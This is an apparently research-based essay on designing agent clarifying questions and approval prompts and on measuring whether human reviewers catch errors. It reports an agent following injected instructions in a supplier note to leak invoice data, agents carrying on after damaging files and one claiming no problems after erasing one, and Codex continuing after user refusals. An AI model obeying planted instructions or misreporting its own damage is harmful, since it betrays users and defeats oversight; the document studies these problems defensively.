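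An agent that has no other work and has already queued its question should keep searching while the person is away as long as q(k) × (η + w/a) is greater than the cost of a search. Here η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, and a is the chance that the person is available in any period. A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which covers the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and a search costs 0.1, the agent should stop after five failed searches.

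When an agent should first ask depends on how much the notification disturbs the person. With the same figures, the agent should ask at once if the disturbance is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the disturbance is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. Suppose each notification, answer and period of delay carries a penalty of 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the fact the agent needs is in the records, and one search is enough to find out. If the agent has nothing else to do, the average penalty is 3.1 for searching first and 3.3 for asking first. If it has one period of other work, the averages are 3.6 and 3.55. Asking first is then slightly better because the person may answer while the agent works, whereas a search would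 delay that work.

In this example, the extra work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks. That seems right, but asking first had an advantage of only 0.05 here, in a model where every question is equally burdensome. If questions get more tiresome as they accumulate, that advantage could easily disappear.

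### Why agents can't rank their own questions

In a simple system, each agent would give its question a priority score, and the person would start with the highest. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on the agent's own task always gives the best order.

The example has three tasks, which could be purchases a manager has delegated. Purchase A is the most urgent, but its missing fact has a 75% chance of being in old orders. Purchase B is a quarter as urgent, and the chance for its fact is only 10%. Purchase C is half as urgent as B, and only the manager knows its missing fact. The manager can answer one question per period, and one search settles whether a fact is in the records.

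If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, at an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.135 for starting with B. If C is waiting too, she should start with B, at an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with A. If she starts with A, there is a 90% chance that B and C will both still need her. If she starts with B, A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving only C. Because C changes the best order of A and B, scoring A and B separately must give the wrong order in one of the two cases.

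Calculating the best plan for all the tasks at once takes too long when there are more than a few. Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves each task alone and then each pair of tasks sharing the person. The extra loss from sharing is the pair's joint loss minus the two separate losses. Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, with losses of 4 and 1 per period of delay, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the extra loss is 2. The policy adds up these extra losses over all the pairs to estimate the loss from each possible next move, and picks the move with the lowest estimate.

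The policy is optimal when no more than two facts are still missing. When only the person can supply the remaining facts, its cost is at most twice the optimum. No such guarantee holds in general while searches can still succeed, but in tests on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above that of the best possible plan, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

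However, those rules are easy to beat. A policy that weighed searching against asking for each agent, but ignored that the agents shared a person, did only about 1% worse than the pairwise one. For someone with three or four agents, most of the benefit seems to come from each agent deciding sensibly for itself. Coordination becomes more valuable as the number grows, and with 48 tasks the pairwise policy did 12% better than the policy that ignored sharing.

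Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with a language model doing the purchasing and a script acting as the manager. The pairwise policy saved 11% compared with ignoring sharing when the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, and 0% to 2.5% in the other three settings. Each setting had only ten runs and the savings varied widely, although the 11% is close to the 9% their model predicts.

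A real system would also have to estimate how often the person is available. When this estimate was too low, the pairwise policy did slightly worse than the one that ignored sharing. The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. It also leaves out the option of acting on a guess and repairing the damage later, which many coding agents do.

### Interrupting people at natural breaks

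The people in these models are either available or not, but a real person may be at their desk and in the middle of something else. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested how much the timing of an interruption matters. Fifty people did short computer tasks, such as adding numbers, filling in a form or answering questions about a passage. Occasionally a second task appeared, in which they had to choose a headline for a news summary or decide what to do with some shares. It appeared in the middle of a main task for half of the participants and between two main tasks for the other half.

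Both groups did the same work, so any difference should come from the timing. People interrupted midway by the second task took 3% to 27% longer to complete the tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. Their anxiety also rose twice as much. Bailey and Konstan tested the explanation that people hold a lot in mind while they work on something and let go of it when they finish, so an interruption at that point disrupts less.

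The main tasks took only about 30 seconds each, so the next natural break was never more than a few seconds away. A programmer hunting for a bug might not reach one for an hour. Participants also had to deal with each interruption immediately, but most people can leave an agent's question on the screen for a minute while they finish a sentence. The experiment is therefore good evidence for holding a question back for a few seconds or minutes, but weaker evidence for holding it back much longer.

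A system also has to recognise a natural break. Iqbal and Bailey write in *Oasis* that researchers in the earlier studies scheduled the interruptions by hand, so it wasn't clear that software could do the same. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), they trained statistical models to find breaks in people's work. The models found breaks reasonably well but were poor at telling major ones from minor ones. Even so, notifications that arrived at breaks caused less frustration, and people reacted to them faster.

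Programming tools can use a simpler signal, because developers mark many of their own breaks with a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added an assistant to a professional code editor that offered suggestions at three moments, and recorded 229 offers during five days of the developers' ordinary work.

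| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer opened it | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | Not reported separately |
| After a request that seemed ambiguous | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer had declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One participant said that after a commit they were still in the frame of mind to want good code. Another saw offers that followed a declined edit as advertising. But the offers differed in content as well as timing, because the assistant proposed a review after a commit and another attempt after a declined edit. A developer who has just rejected the AI's work may not want more of it at any time. The count also includes every offer that people opened, whether or not they followed the advice.

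These were optional suggestions, so the percentages don't show how carefully people would answer an approval prompt at the same moments. Kuo and colleagues showed the suggestions in a small notice that people could expand when they were ready, and that design probably does carry over to approval prompts. It replaced a chat panel that opened by itself, which developers found intrusive in interviews before the study.

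*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a 2026 paper, notes that existing writing assistants also often time their questions by such events, and it adds more specific conditions for when an assistant should speak up after one.

An agent working in the background may reach a natural break between two stages of its task while its user is halfway through writing an email. The agent can queue its question and do other work until the user pauses, as in the model by Wang and colleagues, but only if it has other work and the answer will be just as useful later. A question about the goal of a short task usually shouldn't wait, but a question about which of two data sources to use often can if the agent has plenty of work that doesn't depend on the answer.

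### Grouping questions

People who check on their agents between other jobs tend to answer several questions in one sitting. Suppose someone needs four minutes to get back into their own work after an interruption and one minute to answer each question. Five questions would take nine minutes in one sitting, compared with 25 if they arrived separately over the afternoon. Wang and colleagues' model doesn't include this effect because it allows only one answer per period, but they note that agents should have their questions ready when such a session starts.

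None of these experiments tested grouped questions, so the best group size is unknown. Grouping can also delay work. If an agent sits idle for an hour because its question is held back, the task loses an hour to save the person a few minutes. An agent that can't continue should therefore ask at the next suitable moment, and the other agents' questions can go to the person at the same time. The person is then interrupted only once, and the waiting agents lose little time.

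Grouping questions also works badly when one answer affects the others. If an agent asks in one message whether it may delete shared branches and how old they must be, a "no" to the first question makes the second pointless. The agent should first ask the question that decides the most, and leave the rest until it has the answer.

Grouping approval prompts is riskier than grouping clarifying questions. Putting twenty approvals in one list saves the user a lot of switching between tasks, but a long run of similar requests leads to rubber-stamping. A short list of different questions about things only the user knows probably avoids much of this problem, because the user can't answer them out of habit.

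Queued questions can also go out of date. An agent that asked at ten o'clock which time zone the sales report should use may have found the answer in the project's settings by eleven. It should then withdraw the question before the person reads it and, when it delivers the report, tell them which time zone it found.

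## What to put in front of the person

Even if a request reaches the right person at a good moment, it may not include enough information for them to answer it well. Most approval prompts show the command the agent wants to run, but it is often hard to tell from a command what it will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt that OpenAI's Codex shows when a user asks it to replace one word in a file. The prompt contains a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error message if it doesn't, makes the replacement, and then searches for both the old word and the new one. The user has to pick out the one part that changes anything. The prompt also has an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, and a user who accepts lets the agent edit any file that way.

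Short commands can hide even more. Approving `python3 setup.py` allows any code in that file to run. Building a project can run code from a library that an attacker has tampered with, and that code might read the user's login keys. Studying either prompt for a full minute would hardly help someone understand what they were approving, so some apparent carelessness may be a reasonable response to an unhelpful screen.

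### 290 reports of mishandled files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any damage. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them enough to decide. (A few reports had both problems.)

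So uninformative prompts were a factor in only about one report in nine. The AI models' mistakes were a factor in 168 reports, and gaps in the software around the models in 218. But Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems with user review are linked, because people who get too many prompts they can't understand end up allowing everything.

The agents often didn't detect the damage either. Where the reports recorded an agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one said there were no problems right after it erased a file. The description in the prompt therefore has to come from software that can observe or work out the command's effects, because an agent describing its own command in plain words may miss them.

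### When every step is allowed

Several harmless steps can also add up to something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent follows an attacker's instructions in a supplier's note and copies the individual invoice lines into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's limit.

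Their design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps that history. Software outside the agent's control records each action and which files went into which. If the agent reads three files and writes a fourth, the ledger treats the fourth as containing material from all three. This may overstate the danger, but it won't lose track of a sensitive source.

The approval screen quotes the user's limit word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, the screen displays one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement. The screen leaves the user to judge whether the action violates the limit.

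Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 volunteers, who each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, six of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 23 seconds |
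| Those details, the user's limit and a log of every step | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 (88%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 (86%) | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but after adjustment the effect could be anything from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

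The better screens also led people to refuse more harmless requests. If one request in a hundred is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study, then over 1,000 requests they would stop about three more unsafe actions with the consequence screen than with the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That may be a good trade for sending financial data outside a company, but it would be a bad one for every command a coding agent runs.

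Software can use the same record to block actions on its own. In tests with two small AI models, the number of runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The software works less well when the record is incomplete. With part of it missing, it caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Hossain and colleagues propose passing uncertain cases to a person and showing what evidence is missing, which seems a better use of someone's attention than approving cases the software can settle. They also warn that people may believe a confident summary that is wrong, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice.

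### Why showing everything doesn't work

In the study above, people did better with a long log than with a short description. But they made only a dozen decisions, and developers who answer prompts all day read differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered its questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 32% said they check which file the request names. About 77% said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when the request is unexpected.

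Many people want more information about what an agent does, but some skip what they already get. In the survey, 58% asked for a lasting record of the agent's actions, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. But 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overloaded. The researchers conclude that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and that tools should make the important parts easier to find.

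The person reading a request has to decide now, so the request should contain only what bears on the decision, with a link to the log. The log can be any length, because people read it to investigate a failure or a request that looks odd.

The researchers also suggest that the prompt show whether and how the person can reverse the action. They found that refusing can be as unclear as approving. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. Codex then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A person who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to its reading that file, or to its using the password at all, and a "no" button doesn't distinguish between the two.

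### Rewriting the branch prompt

These findings suggest that a request should contain the decision, the reason the agent can't make it, the real options and their consequences, what the person could undo later, a recommendation if there are grounds for one, and what will happen if nobody answers. Experiments have tested some of these elements separately, but nobody has tested them all together.

For the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", an ordinary approval prompt might look like this:

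```
Allow this command?
git branch -r --list 'origin/feature/*' | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete
[Yes]   [Yes, and don't ask again]   [No]
```

The agent could investigate first and then send this:

> Should the clean-up include four old branches on the team's server?
>
> You asked to "clean up old branches", which could mean only the ones on this computer or the shared ones too. Nothing in the project settles it. The agent has already deleted the 11 on this computer, because all their work is in the main code.
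>
> 1. Leave the server as it is. You can still delete the branches later. (Recommended, because you didn't mention the server.)
> 2. Delete the four branches. You created them all, and nobody has changed them since March. Two contain work that isn't in the main code. The agent will first save a copy of each on this computer so that you can restore them.
>
> The server also has two branches that colleagues changed this week. They will stay whichever option you choose. Without an answer, the agent will leave all six and list them in its summary.
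>
> Show branch names | Show commands

In the first line, the agent now asks about the server, which the user understands, instead of a command they may not understand. It no longer asks about the local branches, because the user wanted them gone under either reading of the request and deleting them loses no work.

The next lines explain why the agent is asking. Without them, the user might assume that the agent has already checked everything and that their approval is only a formality. Quoting the user's request, as on the ledger's screen, lets them compare the proposal with what they asked for.

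The new prompt offers a choice between two outcomes instead of asking for a yes or no. Refusing the old command wouldn't have told the agent what was wrong with it, but choosing option 1 rules out the deletion by any method. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend offering alternatives before consequential actions, and people seem to engage with choices, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans. The options leave out the two branches that contain recent work by the user's colleagues because the user has no right to approve deleting that work.

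The second option includes the fact most likely to change the user's mind, that two of the branches contain work that exists nowhere else in the project. The software should get this fact from the version-control system, not from the agent's account. The evidence should also be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations made people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes only when checking took less effort than doing the task themselves. Here, one click shows the branch names.

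The user's approval has to cover only those four names. The original command would delete whatever matched its pattern when it ran, including a branch a colleague had created a minute earlier.

Saving copies of the branches changes the risk as well as the prompt's wording. The agent must make the copies, and the software must confirm that they exist, before the prompt can truthfully say that the user can restore the branches. Even then, a colleague could still lose time looking for a branch before it's restored.

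The last change concerns what happens if the user doesn't answer. The default should be the outcome they can most easily change later, which here means keeping the branches. A timeout shouldn't count as approval, because the user may just be away.

The new request is much longer than the old one, so it makes sense only for the few questions that rules and automated checks can't settle.

### Does a recommendation help or anchor?

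The rewritten prompt recommends an option, and designers disagree about whether it should. A recommendation can improve a decision, but people also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

In two experiments, clinicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw an AI's suggestions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians difficult cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own view before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and the clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources alone. In a trial on kidney disease, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with AI suggestions and 37.2% without. The suggestions rarely turned a right answer into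 a wrong one.

Showing people an AI's advice before they judge a case can hurt when the advice is wrong and help when it is right. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI. When the AI contradicted the evidence, 66% of the people who judged before seeing its verdict got the case right, compared with 37% of those who saw the verdict first. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of those who saw its verdict first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it.

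The two sets of results are compatible. Advice helps on average if the adviser is right more often than the person, even though the person then makes more of the adviser's mistakes. In the kidney trial, the AI alone scored 77.1%, so following it was usually wise. An agent asking a clarifying question is in a much weaker position to give advice, because it doesn't know the answer. For example, it has no good grounds for telling a manager what counts as a quick pit stop.

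The agent may still have reason to recommend the safer choice. If the branch prompt anchors the user on leaving the server alone, the worst result is some clutter that the user can remove later. Recommending deletion would be more dangerous, even if that recommendation were right more often.

Agents can also report facts without recommending anything. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a description, their decisions remained as unbiased as without it. "Two branches contain work that isn't in the main code" is a flag of this kind, and it is useful with or without a recommendation.

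An AI can also anchor on the person's view. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 29 cases where it had the doctor's answers, its own list still contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases without those answers. The model was a version of GPT-4, and newer ones may do better, but someone who wants an independent second opinion should get the agent's view before giving their own.

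### Making people think first

If early advice anchors people, one remedy is to make them commit to a view before they see the advice. Researchers call this kind of measure a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice on three quarters of the meals. Some people had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the advice immediately with an explanation, and others got no advice.

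When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its advice and explanation immediately, 27% with a forcing device, and 49% with no AI at all. Forcing helped, but people would still have done better without the advice in these cases. The three devices didn't differ clearly from one another, which suggests that the delay may matter as much as stating a view.

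Across all the meals, people were right 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Those averages imply that forcing made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right, because they followed good advice less often. By this rough arithmetic, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five, and an agent's routine actions are wrong far less often than that. The case for forcing is better where a rare mistake does much more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

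The forcing designs did irritate people, but less than the study's usual summary suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 on average with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex, and the people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. The whole session took only about 15 minutes, and a design that is tolerable for that long could become maddening over several days of use.

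Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing devices helped people who enjoy mental effort find the best replacement when the AI was wrong, but the improvement for everyone else was too small to distinguish from chance. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing devices did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy mental effort less.

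People who commit to a view first may still abandon it. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, some participants judged the defendant alone, then saw the AI's wrong verdict and could accept or change it. Their accuracy after seeing it was 43%, which wasn't clearly better than the 34% for people who had seen the verdict from the start. A system that asks for someone's view should therefore keep it on the screen beside the agent's, so the person can at least see when they are about to change their mind.

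*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested exercises that make people think before they accept AI work, using an agent-like task. The study gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before deciding whether to accept a draft, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed clearly from people who did no exercise. In one adjusted analysis, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise. Participants found the exercise about changes more helpful than the one about assumptions, although those who did it accepted more flawed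 drafts.

This evidence gives only weak support for making people do exercises before they approve things, and none for doing it at every prompt. The agent can instead state the assumption that matters and ask whether it is right, which takes the user less effort. For example, "This plan assumes that 'old branches' includes the ones on the server" takes a few seconds to read, and the user already knows whether it is right.

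### When undo can replace the question

Even a good request interrupts someone, and sometimes the system can avoid asking by making the action reversible. YoloFS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, does this for files. It sits between the agent and the disk and stages every change, which means putting it in a holding area. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the user's files don't change until the user reviews and accepts the changes. After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier state if the list looks wrong.

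Staging can't take back a secret that the agent has already read, so YoloFS also has rules about which files a command may open. Suppose a tampered library tries to read the user's login key during a build. The build starts without a prompt, but YoloFS stops the library from reading the key and asks the user whether to allow it. The user can easily answer that question, but couldn't have spotted the problem from the build command. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

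YoloFS keeps an agent's file changes in a holding area where the user can reject them. It was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks, written for the test, in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks, and in the other it examined the program and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3 it accepted changes that looked like part of the job, such as a deployment script deleting the source folder after copying it, but the user could still reject those changes.

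No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether a user would have rejected them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing folder easy to notice. On a large project, a user might face hundreds of changes at the end of a session, and people overlook small errors in lists like that. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish one logical unit of work and then show its changes together, which would at least keep each list short.

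On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 answers from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and both completed nearly all the tasks. Codex, which relies on a sandbox, also needed 0.4. The reduction is slightly overstated because the count leaves out the final review, and the script that played the user always chose "don't ask again" when it could.

Under the ask-or-act rule, undo can remove the need for a prompt. If undo cut the time to repair the shared test database from 200 minutes to 5, the expected loss from the script would fall from 4 minutes to 6 seconds, and even a perfect reviewer wouldn't be worth interrupting. This holds only if somebody notices the mistake while undo still works. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% later and 8% never.

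Undo also has to cover everything the action changed. YoloFS could hold back the deletion of the 11 local branches, which are files on the user's computer, but not the deletion of branches on a server. It wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database either, because the agent deleted it through a cloud provider. For actions like these, the remote system needs its own backup or holding area.

Some actions can't be undone by restoring a backup. An agent can draft an email without approval because the user can edit or discard the draft. Sending an important email does need approval, because the recipient may read it within seconds and act on it. A mail program can hold each message for a minute before sending, but this protects only a user who is watching. If the user is away, the draft should wait for approval, with the recipient, the attachments and the source of any sensitive figures at the top.

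## How to tell whether human review works

Suppose a coding agent sends a person 1,000 approval prompts, and 10 of them propose something harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.0% of the prompts and a reviewer who never looks would approve 100%, so their approval rates would differ by one percentage point. Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, would approve about 99.9%.

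Real reviewers also refuse some harmless actions, which makes the approval rate even harder to interpret. A reviewer who catches all 10 harmful actions and wrongly refuses 2% of the others approves 97.0% of prompts, the same rate as a reviewer who refuses 3% at random and stops, on average, 0.3 of the 10.

The same problem arises outside coding. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, an algorithm that helps Spanish police assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. We can't tell whether they overrode the wrong ones or a few at random without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

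### Planting errors

The most direct way to learn whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some and count how many they catch. Anthropic did this once with its 1,053 testers, but an organisation can also do it routinely. In security screening, Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular tests of this kind, recording how accurately and quickly people respond, provided the tests don't harm anyone or make the reviewers' real work worse.

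Small tests give very uncertain results. Suppose a company plants 20 dangerous commands among a developer's prompts and she catches 3, a detection rate of 15%. The 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from 3.2% to 37.9%. At the low end, she would have a 2.5% chance of catching 3 or more, and at the high end, a 2.5% chance of catching 3 or fewer.

With 100 planted errors and the same 15%, the interval is about 9% to 24%. With 200, it is about 10% to 21%. But if the company plants one error in every 50 prompts and the developer answers 50 prompts a day, 20 planted errors take 20 working days and 200 take most of a year, by which time she will probably be using a different agent.

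Combining many people's results to judge the prompt is more practical than judging each person. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a new prompt design has raised detection from 15% to 30%, a company needs about 120 planted errors under each design. Twelve developers who are each shown 20 planted errors in a month could supply the required 240. The company could still miss a developer who catches nothing if it looks only at the average.

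The detection rate should also be compared with the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary prompts a person refuses. Someone who refuses 15% of all prompts at random will catch about 15% of the planted errors. The developer caught 3 of 20, which is some evidence of attention if she refuses only 2% of ordinary prompts, but no evidence if she refuses 15%.

Planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because easier ones will make reviewers' scores too high. Planting also changes how often reviewers see dangerous requests. If 1% of ordinary prompts are harmful and the company adds another 2%, reviewers see them three times as often, which may keep them more alert. That is useful while the planting continues, but the scores will then overstate how well reviewers would do without planted errors.

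As in Anthropic's experiment, the software must also block a planted command from running if the reviewer approves it. Someone who catches a planted error should learn at once that it was a test, or they may spend an hour investigating what went wrong with the agent.

### Signs in everyday records

Companies can also look for signs of inattention in the records of ordinary work. An August 2026 position paper by Mitchell and colleagues describes several, including review time that doesn't increase with the complexity of the request. At four words a second, a 200-word script takes 50 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it. A long review time doesn't show that someone did read it, since they may have been doing something else. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring average review time, but a company can see this pattern only if it averages simple and complex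 requests separately.

Another sign is that the person disagrees with the agent less often as a session goes on. A person who refuses 3% of prompts will refuse one or two in a session of 50, so a single session can't show a decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1.5%, a company needs about 1,500 prompts from early in people's sessions and another 1,500 from late in them. Even then, refusals may have fallen because the agent made better proposals once it understood the project.

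Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. With the rewritten branch prompt, for example, the software could record whether users opened the list of names before choosing to delete the branches. Someone who never opens the list for a large deletion probably isn't checking, though a user who created the branches may not need to look.

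Auditors can also re-examine a sample of past decisions. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sample size and recommends including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. But if a reviewer wrongly approved 10 harmful actions out of 1,000, a random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of them. In its 2025 report, the EDPS recommends sampling risky actions more heavily, which helps. It also warns that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect, so sampling can improve later reviews but can't prevent harm from the errors it finds.

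Another way to estimate how many harmful actions get through is to have a second person review the same actions independently. Suppose Ana stops 6 harmful actions, Ben stops 5, and 3 are on both lists. Ben caught half of the actions that Ana caught, so he probably catches about half of all harmful actions. Since he caught 5, there were about 10 in total. Together they stopped 8, so about 2 got through. This method doesn't require planting errors, but the estimate will be too low if both people catch the obvious cases and miss the same disguised ones.

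### Whether review changed the outcome

A reviewer can read carefully without improving outcomes. The EDPS report defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A company can begin by checking whether each action its reviewers refused was harmful. If they refused 30 actions and 5 were harmful, the review prevented 5 harmful actions and held up 25 harmless ones.

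That check doesn't show what would have happened without the reviewer, since a later test or an automated check might have stopped the same five. For low-risk actions that people can undo, a company could send a random half to a reviewer, let the other half through, and compare the harm. Harm is usually too rare for this comparison to work well. If 10 in 1,000 actions are harmful and reviewers stop 13.6% of the harmful ones, the company would need about 78,000 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

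An experiment can instead vary the quality of the system's advice. The EDPS report describes a study by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending saw recommendations from either an AI designed to reduce bias or one without that protection. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so their review wasn't filtering out unfair advice. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Spotting unfairness is a different task from spotting a dangerous command, but the same experimental design would work for coding agents.

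Clarifying questions are easier to test. The agent can record its best guess before it asks, without showing it to the user. If users' answers to one type of question match the guess 98% of the time, the agent should probably stop asking it unless a wrong guess would do serious harm. If they match only 60% of the time, the question is worth asking.

### The side effects of measuring people

Records of how long someone takes to approve each request also show how hard they seem to be working. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews. The statistics above are another reason not to use the data that way, because a developer who catches 3 of 20 planted errors may be no worse than a colleague who catches 6.

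A measure of review also becomes less useful once reviewers make it their target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A reviewer who knows that software is timing them can wait 30 seconds before clicking. They can also open the details without reading them, or refuse a few harmless requests just to look independent. Tests with planted errors are harder to cheat, but reviewers can warn each other about the errors and may learn to recognise their style.

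Targets can also discourage careful review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used income data to issue debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking each notice. According to the EDPS report, internal targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. In Poland, client advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in those offices reflects the managers' preferences.

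Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. The EDPS recommends investigating the causes of a failure instead of blaming the operator. Both recommendations are sensible, but staff have to trust managers to follow them. A tool for individual developers could avoid much of this problem by showing the results only to the person being tested.

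### Remedies for weak review

The paper by Mitchell and colleagues also lists ways to improve review, in six groups. It surveys earlier research and adds some new proposals, but reports no experiments of its own. The evidence varies a great deal from group to group.

| Group | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at chosen moments | Recording your own view before seeing the agent's; answering "What assumption does this approval rest on?" | Experiments on forced effort show limited benefits, mainly when the AI is wrong |
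| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do unasked; automated checks first; reviewing related changes together | Tests of automated checks on coding agents are encouraging; reviewing changes together is mostly a proposal |
| Monitoring of behaviour | Planted errors; review times; requests for more information | Screeners already work with planted threats; tracking requests for information is a new proposal |
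| Training | Doing the task without AI; learning which errors to expect | The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced over-reliance |
| Workload | Breaks; rotation between tasks; shared shifts | The case rests on older research into fatigue and automation |
| Role design | Choosing competent reviewers who don't gain from approval; rewarding careful work | Robodebt illustrates the harm of bad incentives, but isn't a test of good ones |

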